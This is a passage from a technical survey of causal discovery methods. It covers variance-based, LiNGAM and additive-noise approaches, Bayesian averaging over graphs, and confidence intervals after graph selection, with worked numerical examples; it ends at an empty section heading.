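Now suppose that X is a length recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. Every value is ten times as large, so the variance of X is 100, and M now has the smallest variance. The method therefore places M first. Given M, the remaining variance is 1 for Y and 64 for X, so X comes last. The method returns the graph X ← M → Y and an effect of 0, but the correct effect is 0.06 per millimetre. If the researcher instead standardises the data, so that each variable has variance 1, all three graphs in the equivalence class fit equally well. Ni therefore advises treating standardisation as a modelling choice, although many analysts do it routinely.

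LiNGAM does not have this weakness, because multiplying a variable by a constant doesn't affect what it is independent of. The additive-noise method also still works after a change from centimetres to millimetres, but it may fail after a change from income to the logarithm of income, because noise that is additive on one scale is not additive on the other. *Post-nonlinear* models address this by allowing an invertible transformation after the noise is added, and Ni reports that the direction is still identifiable in many such models.

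Equal variances are most plausible when the variables are of the same kind and come from the same instrument. Peters and Bühlmann compared their equal-variance model with a linear Gaussian model with unrestricted variances on seven sets of gene-activity measurements, scoring each model on its fit with a penalty for complexity. The equal-variance model scored better on two of the seven. For one of those two, from colon tissue, the equal-variance search produced a graph with 192 links and GES produced one with 217. The graphs shared 91 links, only 61 of which had the same direction.

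Peters and Bühlmann tested violations of the equal-variance assumption in simulations with ten variables, drawing the noise variances at random from a range around 1. Even with a range from 0.1 to 1.9, their method did no worse than PC. With a range from only 0.7 to 1.3, the comparison of fit already favored the unrestricted model over the equal-variance one in 64 percent of runs.

Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, argue that researchers choose among such assumptions mostly by convention. The cruder rule of sorting variables by variance recovers the causal order in many simulated benchmarks, but researchers usually regard that as a flaw in the benchmarks. They accept the theorem that assumes equal error variances, although that assumption also depends on the units of measurement.

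A version of the idea for counts avoids the problem of units, because the unit of a count is fixed. Suppose each count follows a Poisson distribution given its causes, so that its variance given those causes equals its mean. A count without causes then has equal mean and variance, while a count with causes has a larger variance than mean. For example, if X has no causes and a mean of 4, and Y given X is Poisson with mean 1 + X, then X has variance 4, while Y has mean 5 and variance 9. Ni cautions that a hidden common cause or a wrong choice of distribution can also produce the extra variance.

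### When the assumptions fail

A hidden common cause is the most serious threat to all three approaches. Suppose that H, with variance 1, influences X and M, and that X influences nothing:

X = 0.8H + noise (variance 0.36)
M = 0.94H + noise (variance 0.68)
Y = 0.8M + noise (variance 1)

X, M and Y have the same variances and covariances as before, up to rounding. The equal-variance method fits them perfectly and estimates an effect of 0.6, but the true effect is 0.

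LiNGAM's result depends on how H and the noises are distributed. If they are all non-Gaussian, regressing M on X leaves a residual that contains H and the noise of X, both of which are also in X. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, the residual cannot be independent of X, and the reverse regression fails for the same reason. With enough data, the analyst will see that neither direction fits, which variances and covariances alone cannot show. But if H and the noise of X are both Gaussian and the other noises are not, the residual is independent of X. LiNGAM then accepts X → M, rejects the reverse, and reports an effect of 0.6 without any warning. Researchers have been extending LiNGAM to hidden causes since 2008, and *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists about half a dozen variants.

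Measurement error has similar consequences. If the recorded X is the true value plus a random error, the recorded value and the residual of M both contain the true value and the error, so LiNGAM's test fails even in the right direction. If the true X and the error are Gaussian and the noise of M is not, the test passes but the slope is too small. An error with variance 1 cuts the slope from 0.75 to 0.375. Once the error variance exceeds 0.5625, the recorded X varies more than M, so the equal-variance method wrongly puts M first in the causal order and estimates the effect of X as 0.

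Additive-noise methods can also fail when an intermediate variable is unrecorded, as *Causal Discovery with Cascade Nonlinear Additive Noise Models* (2019) describes. Suppose Z = X + noise and Y = Z² + noise. Each step has additive noise, but a researcher who never recorded Z sees Y = X² + 2X·(noise of Z) + other terms. The spread of Y at a given X grows with the size of X, so the true direction can fail the additive-noise test. Linear models don't have this problem, because two linear steps with additive noise combine into one.

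Nearly Gaussian noise is probably more common than any exact violation, because a noise term stands for everything left out of an equation, and a sum of many small independent influences is close to Gaussian. Kugler and colleagues point out that there is no theory for how many cases DirectLiNGAM needs at a given departure from the Gaussian shape. A rough calculation for X and M gives some idea. The simplest way to detect the wrong direction is to check whether M² is correlated with the squared residual. The strength of that correlation depends on the *excess kurtosis* of the noises, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to a Gaussian, whose excess kurtosis is 0.

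| Distribution of both noises | Excess kurtosis | Correlation of M² and squared residual | Cases needed to reject M → X four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.2 | −0.41 | about 45 |
| Student's t, 16 degrees of freedom | 0.5 | 0.10 | about 800 |
| Student's t, 64 degrees of freedom | 0.1 | 0.02 | about 16,000 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

A better test might need fewer cases, but no test can avoid the steep rise towards the bottom of the table.

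In simulations by Kugler and colleagues, with 50 variables and 1,000 cases, DirectLiNGAM also made more mistakes as the noise approached the Gaussian shape, while a search that uses only variances and covariances was unaffected. In one setting the covariance search came closer to the true graph even though the noise was clearly non-Gaussian, because the random graphs in that test had small equivalence classes, which left few arrow directions undetermined. On long chains like X → M → Y, where the class has as many members as there are variables, DirectLiNGAM came closer to the true graph. The shape of the data is most useful when independences leave many directions open.

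*Causal discovery under mean independence and linearity* (2026) notes that LiNGAM can give wrong conclusions when the noises are not independent, and replaces independence with a weaker, one-sided condition on averages. Roughly, the noises of variables earlier in the causal order may affect the spread of a later variable's noise but not its mean. The abalone data have noise of this kind, since shell length varies by different amounts at different ages. Like DirectLiNGAM, the algorithm finds a variable without causes, subtracts its contribution and repeats the process on the rest.

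The weaker assumption also loses some information. Suppose M = X + noise, where X and the noise have the same uniform distribution. By symmetry, the average of X among cases with a given M is M/2, so the residual of the backward regression has mean 0 at every value of M. Only the residual's spread changes with M. LiNGAM can use that change to find the direction, but a method that relies on averages cannot.

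### Which assumptions the data can check

Cartwright could fairly ask what justifies assuming equal variances or additive noise. Defenders of these methods reply that data can contradict such assumptions, which is not always true of faithfulness. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2012) make this case in detail in *Identifiability of Causal Graphs using Functional Models*. Their method, like that of Hoyer and colleagues, can return several graphs that fit the data, or none. Faithfulness sometimes fails without any such signal, because effects that cancel exactly can produce data faithful to a wrong graph.

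They simulated such a cancellation with uniform noise in 100 data sets of 400 cases each. PC returned a wrong graph every time. Their method found the right graph 89 times and never returned a wrong one. In a second simulation, where neither faithfulness nor additive noise held, PC was again always wrong and their method always returned "I do not know". Even when its assumptions held, their method returned 8 wrong graphs out of 100 on one set of curved relationships.

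The method still fails without warning when the true graph violates its assumptions and a wrong graph satisfies them. If the true graph in the running example is X ← M → Y with unequal noise variances, the equal-variance chain still fits perfectly, and the method returns 0.6 instead of 0. Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, defend additive-noise methods by arguing that such failures require a precise match between the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that produces the effect. The same reasoning applies here, since no graph with equal variances would fit if the noise variance of X in the true graph were 0.7 instead of 0.64.

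This argument is good for systems without hidden causes, but it doesn't cover the example with H, where LiNGAM went wrong simply because H and the noise of X were Gaussian. Shimizu and colleagues expect trouble only from "pathological cases constructed by mischievous data designers", which seems too optimistic, since Gaussian common causes are not unusual. They accept that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions, and they recommend LiNGAM for producing educated guesses that experiments can test. Maathuis and colleagues proposed IDA for much the same purpose.

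Passing a test also means little in a small sample. With 1,000 cases and noise as close to Gaussian as in the third row of the table above, both X → M and M → X would usually pass, so the correct conclusion would be that the direction is unknown. DirectLiNGAM would still return a complete causal order, which is one reason statisticians have begun to construct confidence sets of causal orders for these models.

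## The view that one should average over graphs

DirectLiNGAM uses one causal order and IDA one equivalence class, even when others fit the data about equally well. IDA's list of possible effects also doesn't show which are more plausible. Bayesian statisticians try to avoid both problems by giving every graph a probability, updating the probabilities with the data, and using them as weights to average the effects that the graphs imply. This technique, *Bayesian model averaging*, is also common in forecasting. It produces a probability distribution for the effect even when the effect is not identified, but the distribution then depends partly on the analyst's prior beliefs about things the data can't determine.

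### From a prior over graphs to a distribution for the effect

The analyst starts by choosing a prior probability P(G) for each graph G. Each graph also needs a prior distribution over its parameters θ, which in a linear model are the coefficients and noise variances. The next step is to compute how probable the data are under each graph, averaged over the parameter values that its prior allows. This number is the graph's *marginal likelihood*:

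m(G) = ∫ P(data | θ, G) · p(θ | G) dθ

A graph with unnecessary arrows usually gets a lower marginal likelihood than a simpler one that fits as well, because it spreads its prior over many parameter values that fit badly. The posterior probability of a graph is its prior times its marginal likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(G | data) = P(G) · m(G) / Σ P(G′) · m(G′), summing over all graphs G′.

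Each graph has its own interventional distribution, which the analyst computes by adjusting for the direct causes of X in that graph. The last step is to average them:

P(y | do(x), data) = Σ P(y | do(x), G, data) · P(G | data), summing over all graphs G.

Averaging over every graph is difficult because there are so many, more than 10⁷² on twenty variables. Most programs therefore take a random walk through the graphs. At each step, the program proposes a small change, such as adding or removing an arrow, and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the change raises the prior times the marginal likelihood. In the long run the walk visits each graph in proportion to its posterior probability, so the average effect along the walk approximates the posterior-weighted average over all graphs.

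*A Bayesian Approach for Estimating Causal Effects from Observational Data* (Pensar, Talvitie and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact method for averaging over graphs with up to about 20 variables. As in IDA, the regression for the effect of X depends on the graph only through the direct causes of X. The method therefore adds up the probabilities of all graphs that give X the same direct causes, then averages over the sets of direct causes instead of over graphs. With 20 variables, the calculation took about 25 minutes on a laptop.

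### How much of the uncertainty more data can remove

The averaged effect is uncertain for two reasons, which a standard formula separates. Writing τ for the effect, Ni gives it as

Var(τ | data) = E[ Var(τ | G, data) ] + Var[ E(τ | G, data) ],

where the outer average and the outer variance run over graphs, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The first term is the ordinary estimation error within each graph, and the second is the disagreement between graphs.

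In the running example, suppose the data have already identified the equivalence class X — M — Y and the three graphs have equal weights. The effect of X on Y is 0.6 in the chain X → M → Y and 0 in the other two graphs, so the average is 0.2. The variance between graphs is (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) / 3 = 0.08, with a square root of about 0.28. In the chain, the estimate from n cases has variance 1.64/n. In the other two graphs, the effect is 0 whatever the coefficients, so it does not have to be estimated.

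| Cases | Average variance within graphs | Variance between graphs | Overall standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0055 | 0.08 | 0.292 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 0.284 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.08 | 0.283 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.08 | 0.283 |

A researcher who chose the chain and ignored the other two graphs would report 0.6 with a standard error of 0.013 at 10,000 cases. Averaging over all three graphs gives a standard deviation more than 20 times as large, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

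The mean and standard deviation also do not show the shape of the distribution. Two thirds of the probability is at exactly 0, and the other third forms a peak around 0.6. With 100 cases, the smallest set that contains 95 percent of the probability is the point 0 and the range from about 0.42 to 0.78, so it excludes the mean, 0.2.

### Why data cannot change the weights within a class

The three graphs in the example describe exactly the same Gaussian distributions, so no data can favour one of them. A careless choice of priors can still make their marginal likelihoods differ. Suppose X and Y are two yes-or-no variables, and an analyst compares X → Y with Y → X. For X → Y, the analyst gives uniform priors to P(X = 1), P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and P(Y = 1 | X = 0). For Y → X, the analyst does the same with the roles swapped. This looks perfectly even-handed. But if X is 1 in 50 of 100 cases and Y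 is 1 in 10 of them, the integrals give

m(Y → X) / m(X → Y) = (51 × 51) / (11 × 91) ≈ 2.6.

The association between X and Y does not affect this ratio. The preference arises only because Y is more lopsided than X. With a million cases in the same proportions, the ratio would still be about 2.8, so a larger sample would not correct the error.

The remedy is to start from one prior on the joint distribution and derive the priors for both graphs from it. For example, a uniform prior on the probabilities of the four combinations of X and Y implies priors on P(X = 1) and P(Y = 1) that peak at one half. The two graphs then have equal marginal likelihoods for every possible data set. Ni credits Dan Geiger and David Heckerman, who in 2002 worked out general conditions under which equivalent graphs get equal marginal likelihoods, a property called *score equivalence*.

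Under score equivalence, the ratio of two equivalent graphs' posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. The data can move weight from one class to another, but within a class the prior fixes the weights permanently. In the running example, several priors seem reasonable:

| Prior within the class | Weight of X → M → Y | Average effect | Standard deviation between graphs |
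|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every graph | 1/3 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Weight in proportion to the number of causal orders that fit the graph | 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Equal weight for every distinct effect | 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| X known to come before M | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The prior in the second row comes from a popular computational shortcut, not from a belief that forks are more common than chains. Some programs search over causal orders instead of graphs, and Pensar and colleagues note that this favours graphs compatible with more orders. The fork X ← M → Y fits two orders and each chain fits only one, so the fork gets half the total weight.

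Graphs should have equal marginal likelihoods only if they describe the same distributions. If the analyst assumes non-Gaussian noise or equal noise variances, the graphs no longer describe the same distributions, and with enough data the posterior can concentrate on one graph. The causal information then comes from the assumption about the noise, and the prior over graphs matters only in small samples.

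### What averaging adds in practice

Castelletti and Consonni (2021), in *Bayesian inference of causal effects from observational data in Gaussian graphical models*, fully develop this approach for Gaussian data. They derive the parameter priors for all graphs from a single prior, so that equivalent graphs receive the same score. They estimate the probability of each equivalence class, average the effects within each class with equal weights, and then average across classes. Except for small graphs, they cannot list every member of a class, so they work with the distinct effects, as local IDA does. In the running example, giving equal weights to the distinct effects would change the answer from 0.2 to 0.3.

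They describe the method as requiring "virtually no user specification", but its answer for an effect like that of X on Y depends entirely on the equal weights.

In *Bayesian causal inference in probit graphical models*, Castelletti and Consonni (2020) model a yes-or-no outcome as whether a hidden continuous variable crosses a threshold. They analysed the activity of 28 genes in 198 breast cancer patients, 62 of whom developed distant metastases. Only IL8 was more likely than not to influence metastasis directly, with a posterior probability of 0.70. The estimated probability of metastasis rose from 0.18 to 0.54 across the range of IL8 activity in the sample.

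The 0.70 measures only the evidence for a direct link between IL8 and metastasis, not the link's direction, because the model assumes from the start that the outcome influences no gene. That assumption is sensible if the genes were measured before the cancer spread. The model also assumes no hidden common causes, which is harder to defend when only 28 of roughly 20,000 genes are included. An unmeasured gene that affected both IL8 and metastasis could produce the same result.

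Their simulations used 20 or 40 variables and 100 to 500 cases. Even in the hardest setting, the median error in the predicted probability of the outcome was about half a percentage point. But the graphs had only about three links for every four variables, so most variables had no effect on the outcome. The median error is therefore a poor guide to the error for the few that did. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) takes the same approach to variables with a fixed set of categories.

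Pensar and colleagues compared averaging with IDA on 50 random linear systems of 20 variables, drawing samples of 50, 200 and 800 cases from each and summarising every method's output by its mean. Averaging had the smallest squared error, and its advantage was largest in small samples. As the sample grew, IDA became nearly as accurate if it started from the true equivalence class or the most probable one. This is expected, since with unlimited data the posterior from averaging converges to IDA's list of effects, with each value weighted by the number of graphs that imply it. Averaging therefore mainly helps with uncertainty about the class, and it adds no information about edge directions within the class.

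Their analysis of real data, 853 measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells, shows the same limit. They ranked all cause–effect pairs by average effect and examined the top 13. Twelve of these come from six pairs of molecules, each listed in both directions. For example, RAF influences MEK with an average effect of 0.35, and MEK influences RAF with 0.33. Seven of the 13 agree with the network that biologists accept, and no graph without cycles could agree with more than seven. So the method found pairs of molecules that are probably connected, but gave only weak evidence for which one acts on the other.

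### Networks trained on simulated causal models

Averaging becomes slow when the relationships are curved, because each graph then needs its own expensive calculation. Several groups have instead trained a neural network to go straight from a data set to the averaged answer. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, generate their training examples in four steps:

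1. Draw a random causal graph.
2. Draw a random function for each variable.
3. Generate between 50 and 750 observational cases.
4. Set one variable from outside in the same system, and record what happens to another.

The network receives the observational cases and the value to which the chosen variable was set, and outputs a probability distribution for the other variable. Training rewards it for giving high probability to the simulated outcome. Many simulated graphs can produce nearly the same observational data, so the best forecast averages over those graphs, weighting each by its share of the simulations that produced similar data. These shares are the graphs' posterior probabilities, so with unlimited training examples and a large enough network, the output equals the Bayesian average with the simulator as the prior.

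The network gets no data from real interventions. Its causal information comes from the simulator, whose programmers know which variable causes which. If a simulator produced the three graphs of the running example equally often, an ideal network would forecast an average effect of 0.2. If it produced the chain twice as often as each of the others, the forecast for the same data would be 0.3.

Dhir and colleagues tested this on two variables with Gaussian noise. When the noise variances were known, the causal direction could be identified, and the network's forecasts approached the true effects as the sample grew. When the direction could not be identified, the forecasts still approached the correct Bayesian average, but they stopped getting closer to the true effects. Giving the network five cases from an intervention in the same system brought its forecasts closer to those effects.

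They also compared the network with methods that average over graphs explicitly and with one that picks a single graph. The test systems had three variables, and their functions were drawn either from small neural networks or from a Gaussian process, which is a standard way to generate random smooth curves. Methods that gave more probability to the true outcomes of interventions got lower scores, so lower is better.

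| Training or method | Score on Gaussian-process functions | Score on neural-network functions |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the same kind of function | 563.9 | 527.9 |
| Network trained on the other kind | 678.0 | 608.3 |
| Network trained on both kinds | 583.9 | 531.0 |
| Best rival that averages over graphs | 628.5 | 588.0 |
| Method that picks a single graph | 749.4 | 815.6 |

The network did best when its training simulator matched the test data. When they didn't match, it did worse than the best other method on both kinds of function, and worse than every other averaging method on Gaussian-process functions. Training on both kinds recovered most of the difference, but in real applications nobody knows which kinds to include. The method that picks a single graph did worst on Gaussian-process functions, but on neural-network functions one of the other averaging methods did worse,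 scoring 851.2 (lower is better). The evidence for averaging is clearer with 40 variables, where the network scored 665.8, the other averaging methods scored between 683.0 and 712.1, and the single-graph method scored 986.0.

One test used real measurements of 11 proteins, along with experiments on five of them. A network trained only on simulations scored 998.9, and the strongest competing method scored 1000.9. The uncertainty on each score was more than 100, so the test could not show which was better.

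Dhir and colleagues describe several related networks that make different causal assumptions. Some receive the true graph as an input and learn only to estimate the effect. One by Sauter and colleagues predicts the effects of interventions without being given the graph, but handles only discrete interventions. DECI, by Geffner and colleagues, was the strongest competitor in most of these tests. It learns a distribution over graphs from the data and assumes additive noise, so it gets its information about causal direction from the same assumption as the methods of Hoyer and colleagues.

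All the networks and samplers tested here assume that there are no hidden common causes. When Dhir and colleagues removed a common cause from the data, the error levelled off above zero, however large the sample. More generally, a posterior gives no probability to anything the prior excludes. For the earlier pair of variables with a correlation of 0.5, averaging over X → Y and Y → X gives a mean effect of 0.25 and rules out negative effects. But if a hidden common cause had a correlation of 0.7 with X, the effect could be as low as −0.35.

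### An average that no graph predicts

Critics object that 0.2 is certain to be wrong, because the effect is 0.6 under the first graph and 0 under the other two. They argue that for a scientist who wants to know how X influences Y, the average adds nothing to the list {0.6, 0} and is more misleading.

The usual reply is that people often have to act before they know the graph, and for many decisions they need the average. Suppose raising X by one unit costs the equivalent of c units of Y, and the decision-maker wants to maximize expected gain. Raising X gains 0.6 − c in the first graph and loses c in the others. With equal weights on the graphs, the expected gain is 0.2 − c.

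| Cost c | Best choice if X → M → Y | Best choice in the other two graphs | Best choice on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Raise X | Leave X alone | Raise X |
| 0.4 | Raise X | Leave X alone | Leave X alone |
| 0.7 | Leave X alone | Leave X alone | Leave X alone |

In the first row, an analyst who acted on the most probable effect, which is 0, would leave X alone and give up an expected gain of 0.1. In the last row, it makes no difference which graph is true.

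In *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, Kaptein (2025) studies when averaging changes the best decision, using the two graphs X → Y and Y → X. His example is a job training programme whose participants find more work. Training may help people find jobs, or people with good prospects may be more likely to sign up. He concludes that averaging is worthwhile when the probabilities of the graphs are not close to 0 or 1, the best action clearly differs between the graphs, and a wrong action would lead to a large loss.

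He also states that the gain from averaging is at least the product of measures of these three conditions and the chance of selecting the wrong graph. This can't hold for every decision. Suppose only two graphs remain, one with an effect of 0.6 and probability 0.9, the other with an effect of 0, and raising X costs 0.1. Averaging and selecting the more probable graph both lead to raising X, so averaging gains nothing, even though the bound is positive.

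He proves in his main theorem that averaging minimises the expected loss if the truth is drawn at random from the analyst's own prior. The result depends mostly on that condition, and follows almost directly from the definition of the averaged decision. He also proves a version for the average over repeated studies, but it too assumes that the graph varies from study to study according to the prior probabilities. Neither result guarantees a good decision when one fixed graph is true and the prior gave it little weight.

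Kaptein then ran 6,400 simulations with samples of 10 to 500 cases. A coin flip decided the true direction, and the relationships were either curved or had noise that varied with the cause, so the data contained some information about direction. He estimated the probability of each graph by repeating the search on 100 resampled data sets and counting how often it chose each direction. Averaging over the graphs reduced the loss by a mean of 0.103 compared with picking the likelier direction. For comparison, ignoring a large effect would produce a loss of about 1.4 in the low-cost setting. The gain was larger in small samples and about half as large when interventions were expensive. He acknowledges that counts from resampling are not true posterior probabilities, and that averaging can do worse than selection if the probabilities are very inaccurate.

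Averaging the effects is also wrong for some kinds of loss. Suppose a laboratory has to name the effect of X and gets paid only if its answer is within 0.1 of the truth. Naming the average effect, 0.2, fails under every graph, while naming 0 succeeds with probability two thirds. A Bayesian would name 0, because Bayesians choose the action with the smallest average loss. Averaging the effects first gives the same answer only for certain losses, such as squared error.

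Kaptein describes a case in which he thinks averaging fails. Two equally probable graphs imply effects of opposite sign, and there is a large penalty unless the action changes the outcome by more than some threshold in either direction. He says averaging may lead to an action near zero, which incurs the penalty under both graphs. That would happen if one averaged the two recommended actions, but his own rule averages the losses and would choose a large action, which avoids the penalty whichever graph is true.

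This answers the complaint that 0.2 matches no graph, but the decision still depends on the prior. Suppose raising X is worthwhile only if its expected effect exceeds 0.25. Someone who gives equal weight to every graph expects an effect of 0.20 and should leave X alone, while someone who gives equal weight to each distinct effect expects 0.30 and should raise X. They would disagree even if they shared the same unlimited data set.

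## Confidence intervals when the graph was learned from the same data

The two Bayesians who disagreed about raising X had the same data but different priors. Confidence intervals need no prior, but a procedure for 95 percent intervals must capture the true effect in at least 95 percent of repeated samples, whichever graph is true. An ordinary regression can give such an interval when the analyst knows the graph, but if the analyst first searches the same data for a graph, the interval misses the true effect too often.

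### Uncertainty that more data removes, and uncertainty that stays

More data cannot show whether the effect of X on Y in the running example is 0.6 or 0. More data does reduce sampling error, which with 100 cases can hide a real association and lead the analyst to choose the wrong equivalence class.

Suppose the analyst is sure of the class X — M — Y. Each possible set of causes for X has its own regression and its own 95 percent interval:

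| Cases | If X has no causes | If M causes X |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 to 0.85 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.575 to 0.625 | −0.025 to 0.025 |

Reporting both intervals adds margins of error, which IDA's list lacks. One of the two intervals is based on the true graph, so their union contains the true effect at least 95 percent of the time.

Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, proves for linear Gaussian models that this also works when the class is unknown, if the analyst reports the intervals for every graph that could be true. Their total length is at most a fixed multiple of the length needed by an analyst who knew the graph. A single unbroken interval would also have to include everything between 0 and 0.6, and that range does not shrink as the sample grows.

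With 20 variables, the causes of X could be any subset of the 18 besides X and Y, so the possible graphs give 262,144 different regressions. Their intervals together could cover almost every plausible value. Most of the methods below try to reduce the number of regressions by discarding graphs that the data contradict while keeping the true one.

### Why the usual interval misses

A common practice is to keep just one graph. *Confidence in Causal Discovery with Linear Causal Models* (2021) objects that this "tacitly conditions away the uncertainty" about the structure. Two variables are enough to show the cost:

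X = noise (variance 1)
Y = 0.3X + noise (variance 1)

An analyst who assumes equal noise variances can infer the causal direction by treating the variable with the smaller variance as the cause. The true variances of X and Y are 1 and 1.09, so in a small sample the order is often reversed. The analyst then concludes that Y causes X and reports that the effect of X on Y is exactly 0.

| Cases | Chance of choosing the wrong direction | Coverage of the nominal 95 percent interval |
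|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 64% |
| 400 | 18% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 88% |
| 2,500 | 1% | 94% |

With 100 cases, the slope of 0.3 is three standard errors from zero. The link is fairly clear, but the inferred direction is not much better than a guess. The regression's standard error reflects uncertainty about the slope but not about the direction.

Searching for a graph can also produce apparent effects between unrelated variables. In *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) ran the GES algorithm on unrelated variables and computed an ordinary 95 percent interval for one of the links it found. With 10 variables, the interval missed the true value of zero more than 5 percent of the time, even with 10,000 cases. By a rough calculation, the usual score at that sample size keeps a link only if the correlation is at least about three standard errors from zero,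 so an ordinary 95 percent interval around it never contains zero. With 45 pairs of variables, GES keeps at least one link, and so produces an error, about a tenth of the time.

The errors are larger in dense systems. Chang, Guo and Malinsky (2024), in *Post-selection inference for causal effects after causal discovery*, simulated 10 variables, each linked to about seven others. They ran the PC algorithm once and computed 95 percent intervals as if its output were correct. The intervals covered the true effect less than 65 percent of the time at every sample size they tried.

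The bootstrap, which repeats the whole analysis on resampled data and reports the range of results, doesn't reliably work either. Its guarantees require an estimate that varies smoothly with the data, but here the estimate jumps when the chosen graph changes. In simulations from *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models* (Strieder and Drton, 2023), nominal 95 percent bootstrap intervals covered a nonzero effect only 70 to 88 percent of the time when the links were weak.

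### Testing every possible effect

Strieder and Drton construct a confidence set for the effect without choosing a graph. For every possible value of the effect, they test whether some model with that effect fits the data acceptably, and they keep the values that pass. They assume linear equations, Gaussian noise, equal noise variances and no hidden common causes.

The test compares the best-fitting model overall with the best-fitting model that has the proposed effect. It rejects the proposed effect only if that effect fits the data badly under every causal order that allows it. A nonzero effect of X on Y requires X to come before Y. An effect of 0 is compatible with any order in which Y comes first, and it can also arise when X comes first if the effects along different paths cancel.

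In the two-variable example, the fit depends on the sum of the noise variances that each model needs. Take a sample of 100 cases whose variances and covariance happen to equal the true ones. X → Y needs a total of 2, and Y → X needs 2.007. The test statistic for "Y comes first" is 200 × ln(2.007/2), or about 0.74, well below the critical value of 3.84, so an effect of 0 stays in the set. If X comes first, the values from 0.05 to 0.55 pass. The result is

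{0} ∪ (0.05, 0.55).

The isolated 0 reflects uncertainty about the direction, and the interval reflects uncertainty about the size of the effect if X → Y. Values such as 0.02 fit neither possibility. With 1,000 similar cases, the statistic for "Y comes first" rises to 7.4, and 0 is no longer in the set, which becomes (0.22, 0.38).

The critical values come from large-sample theory. Strieder and Drton also give a version that is valid at any sample size:

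1. Split the data at random into two parts, and fit the best model to the first part.
2. For each possible effect t, find the model with effect t that makes the second part most probable, searching over all graphs.
3. Divide the probability of the second part under the model from step 1 by its probability under the model from step 2.
4. Keep t if this ratio is at most 20.

To see why this works, suppose t is the true effect. The true model is then among those searched in step 2, so the ratio is at most

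(probability of the second part under the fitted model) / (its probability under the true model).

The model is fitted without using the second part of the data. Take the probability the fitted model gives to that second part, divided by the probability under the true model. Averaged over data from the true model, this ratio is exactly 1, because the true probabilities cancel and the fitted model's probabilities add up to 1. A positive quantity with an average of 1 exceeds 20 at most one time in 20, so the procedure wrongly rejects the true effect at most 5 percent of the time.

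Ni warns that if the search in step 2 does not find the best model, the ratio is too large and the program may reject the true effect too often.

In the simulations with weak links where the bootstrap failed, the large-sample version covered the true effect 98 to 100 percent of the time. This is more than the intended 95 percent, so its confidence sets are longer than necessary, and the split version's are longer still. The method also takes a lot of computation, although the program tests causal orders instead of graphs. Twelve variables have more than 10²⁶ possible graphs but only about 479 million orders, and the program can reject many of these orders after checking their first few variables.

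Strieder and Drton also applied the large-sample version to 10 of the 11 signalling molecules that Pensar and colleagues analysed. Their sets contained 84 of the 90 pairwise effects, while bootstrap sets contained 66 with an equal-variance search and 72 with LiNGAM. But 67 of Strieder and Drton's 90 sets contained both 0 and nonzero values. The "true" effects were regression coefficients based on the network that biologists accept, so the comparison tests how the methods handle an unknown graph but does not show whether they predict the results of experiments.

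### Sets of causal orders

Equal noise variances are a strong assumption. Wang, Kolar and Drton (2023), in *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings*, instead assume independent additive noise, as LiNGAM and the additive-noise methods do. They test each causal order as a whole. In the right order, the residual from regressing each variable on all the earlier ones should be unrelated even to curved functions of those variables, such as squares and sines. The test repeats the calculation with randomly drawn residuals to judge how strong a relation chance alone would produce. The confidence set contains every order that passes.

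For the total effect of X on Y in a linear model, they divide the permitted error in half. A 95 percent interval takes these steps:

1. Build a 97.5 percent confidence set of orders.
2. For each order in the set with X before Y, regress Y on X and everything that precedes X, and compute a 97.5 percent interval for the coefficient of X.
3. Add the value 0 if any order in the set puts Y before X.
4. Report all of these values together.

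The result can miss the true effect only if the set omits the true order or the interval for that order misses the effect. Each happens at most 2.5 percent of the time in large samples, so the result misses the true effect at most 5 percent of the time.

They tested this on simulated systems of 10 variables, aiming for 80 percent coverage. For comparison, they took the single causal order that DirectLiNGAM found and treated it as known.

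| Noise | Cases | Coverage, single order | Median length, single order | Coverage, set of orders | Median length, set of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma (skewed) | 250 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Gamma (skewed) | 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| Laplace (symmetric) | 250 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Laplace (symmetric) | 2,000 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

With eight times as much data, the single-order intervals were a third as long but contained the true effect only slightly more often. DirectLiNGAM's order gave a valid adjustment set in only 26 to 55 percent of the data sets. Intervals based on the set of orders contain the true effect much more often than their target rate. With symmetric noise, where the test rejects fewer wrong orders, these intervals are four to five times as long.

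If the noise is Gaussian and the equations are linear, the test cannot reject any order. The guarantee still holds, but the answer includes the interval for every possible order. In the running example, the answer has one piece around 0.6 and another around 0, slightly wider than in the table at the start of this section.

Wang and colleagues also analysed the daily stock returns of 12 industries from 2019 to 2023. The 95 percent set kept about one in 45,000 of the possible orders, or roughly 10,000, all with utilities first. DirectLiNGAM put manufacturing before chemicals, which implies that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. The 90 percent confidence set for that effect was

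{0} ∪ (0.268, 0.413) ∪ (0.980, 1.093).

This reflects the uncertainty better than a bare 0 does, but the method assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which may not hold here. Wang and colleagues attribute the place of utilities to the fact that their prices track interest rates and market uncertainty. If so, interest rates are probably a hidden common cause of all 12 returns.

### Adding noise to the search

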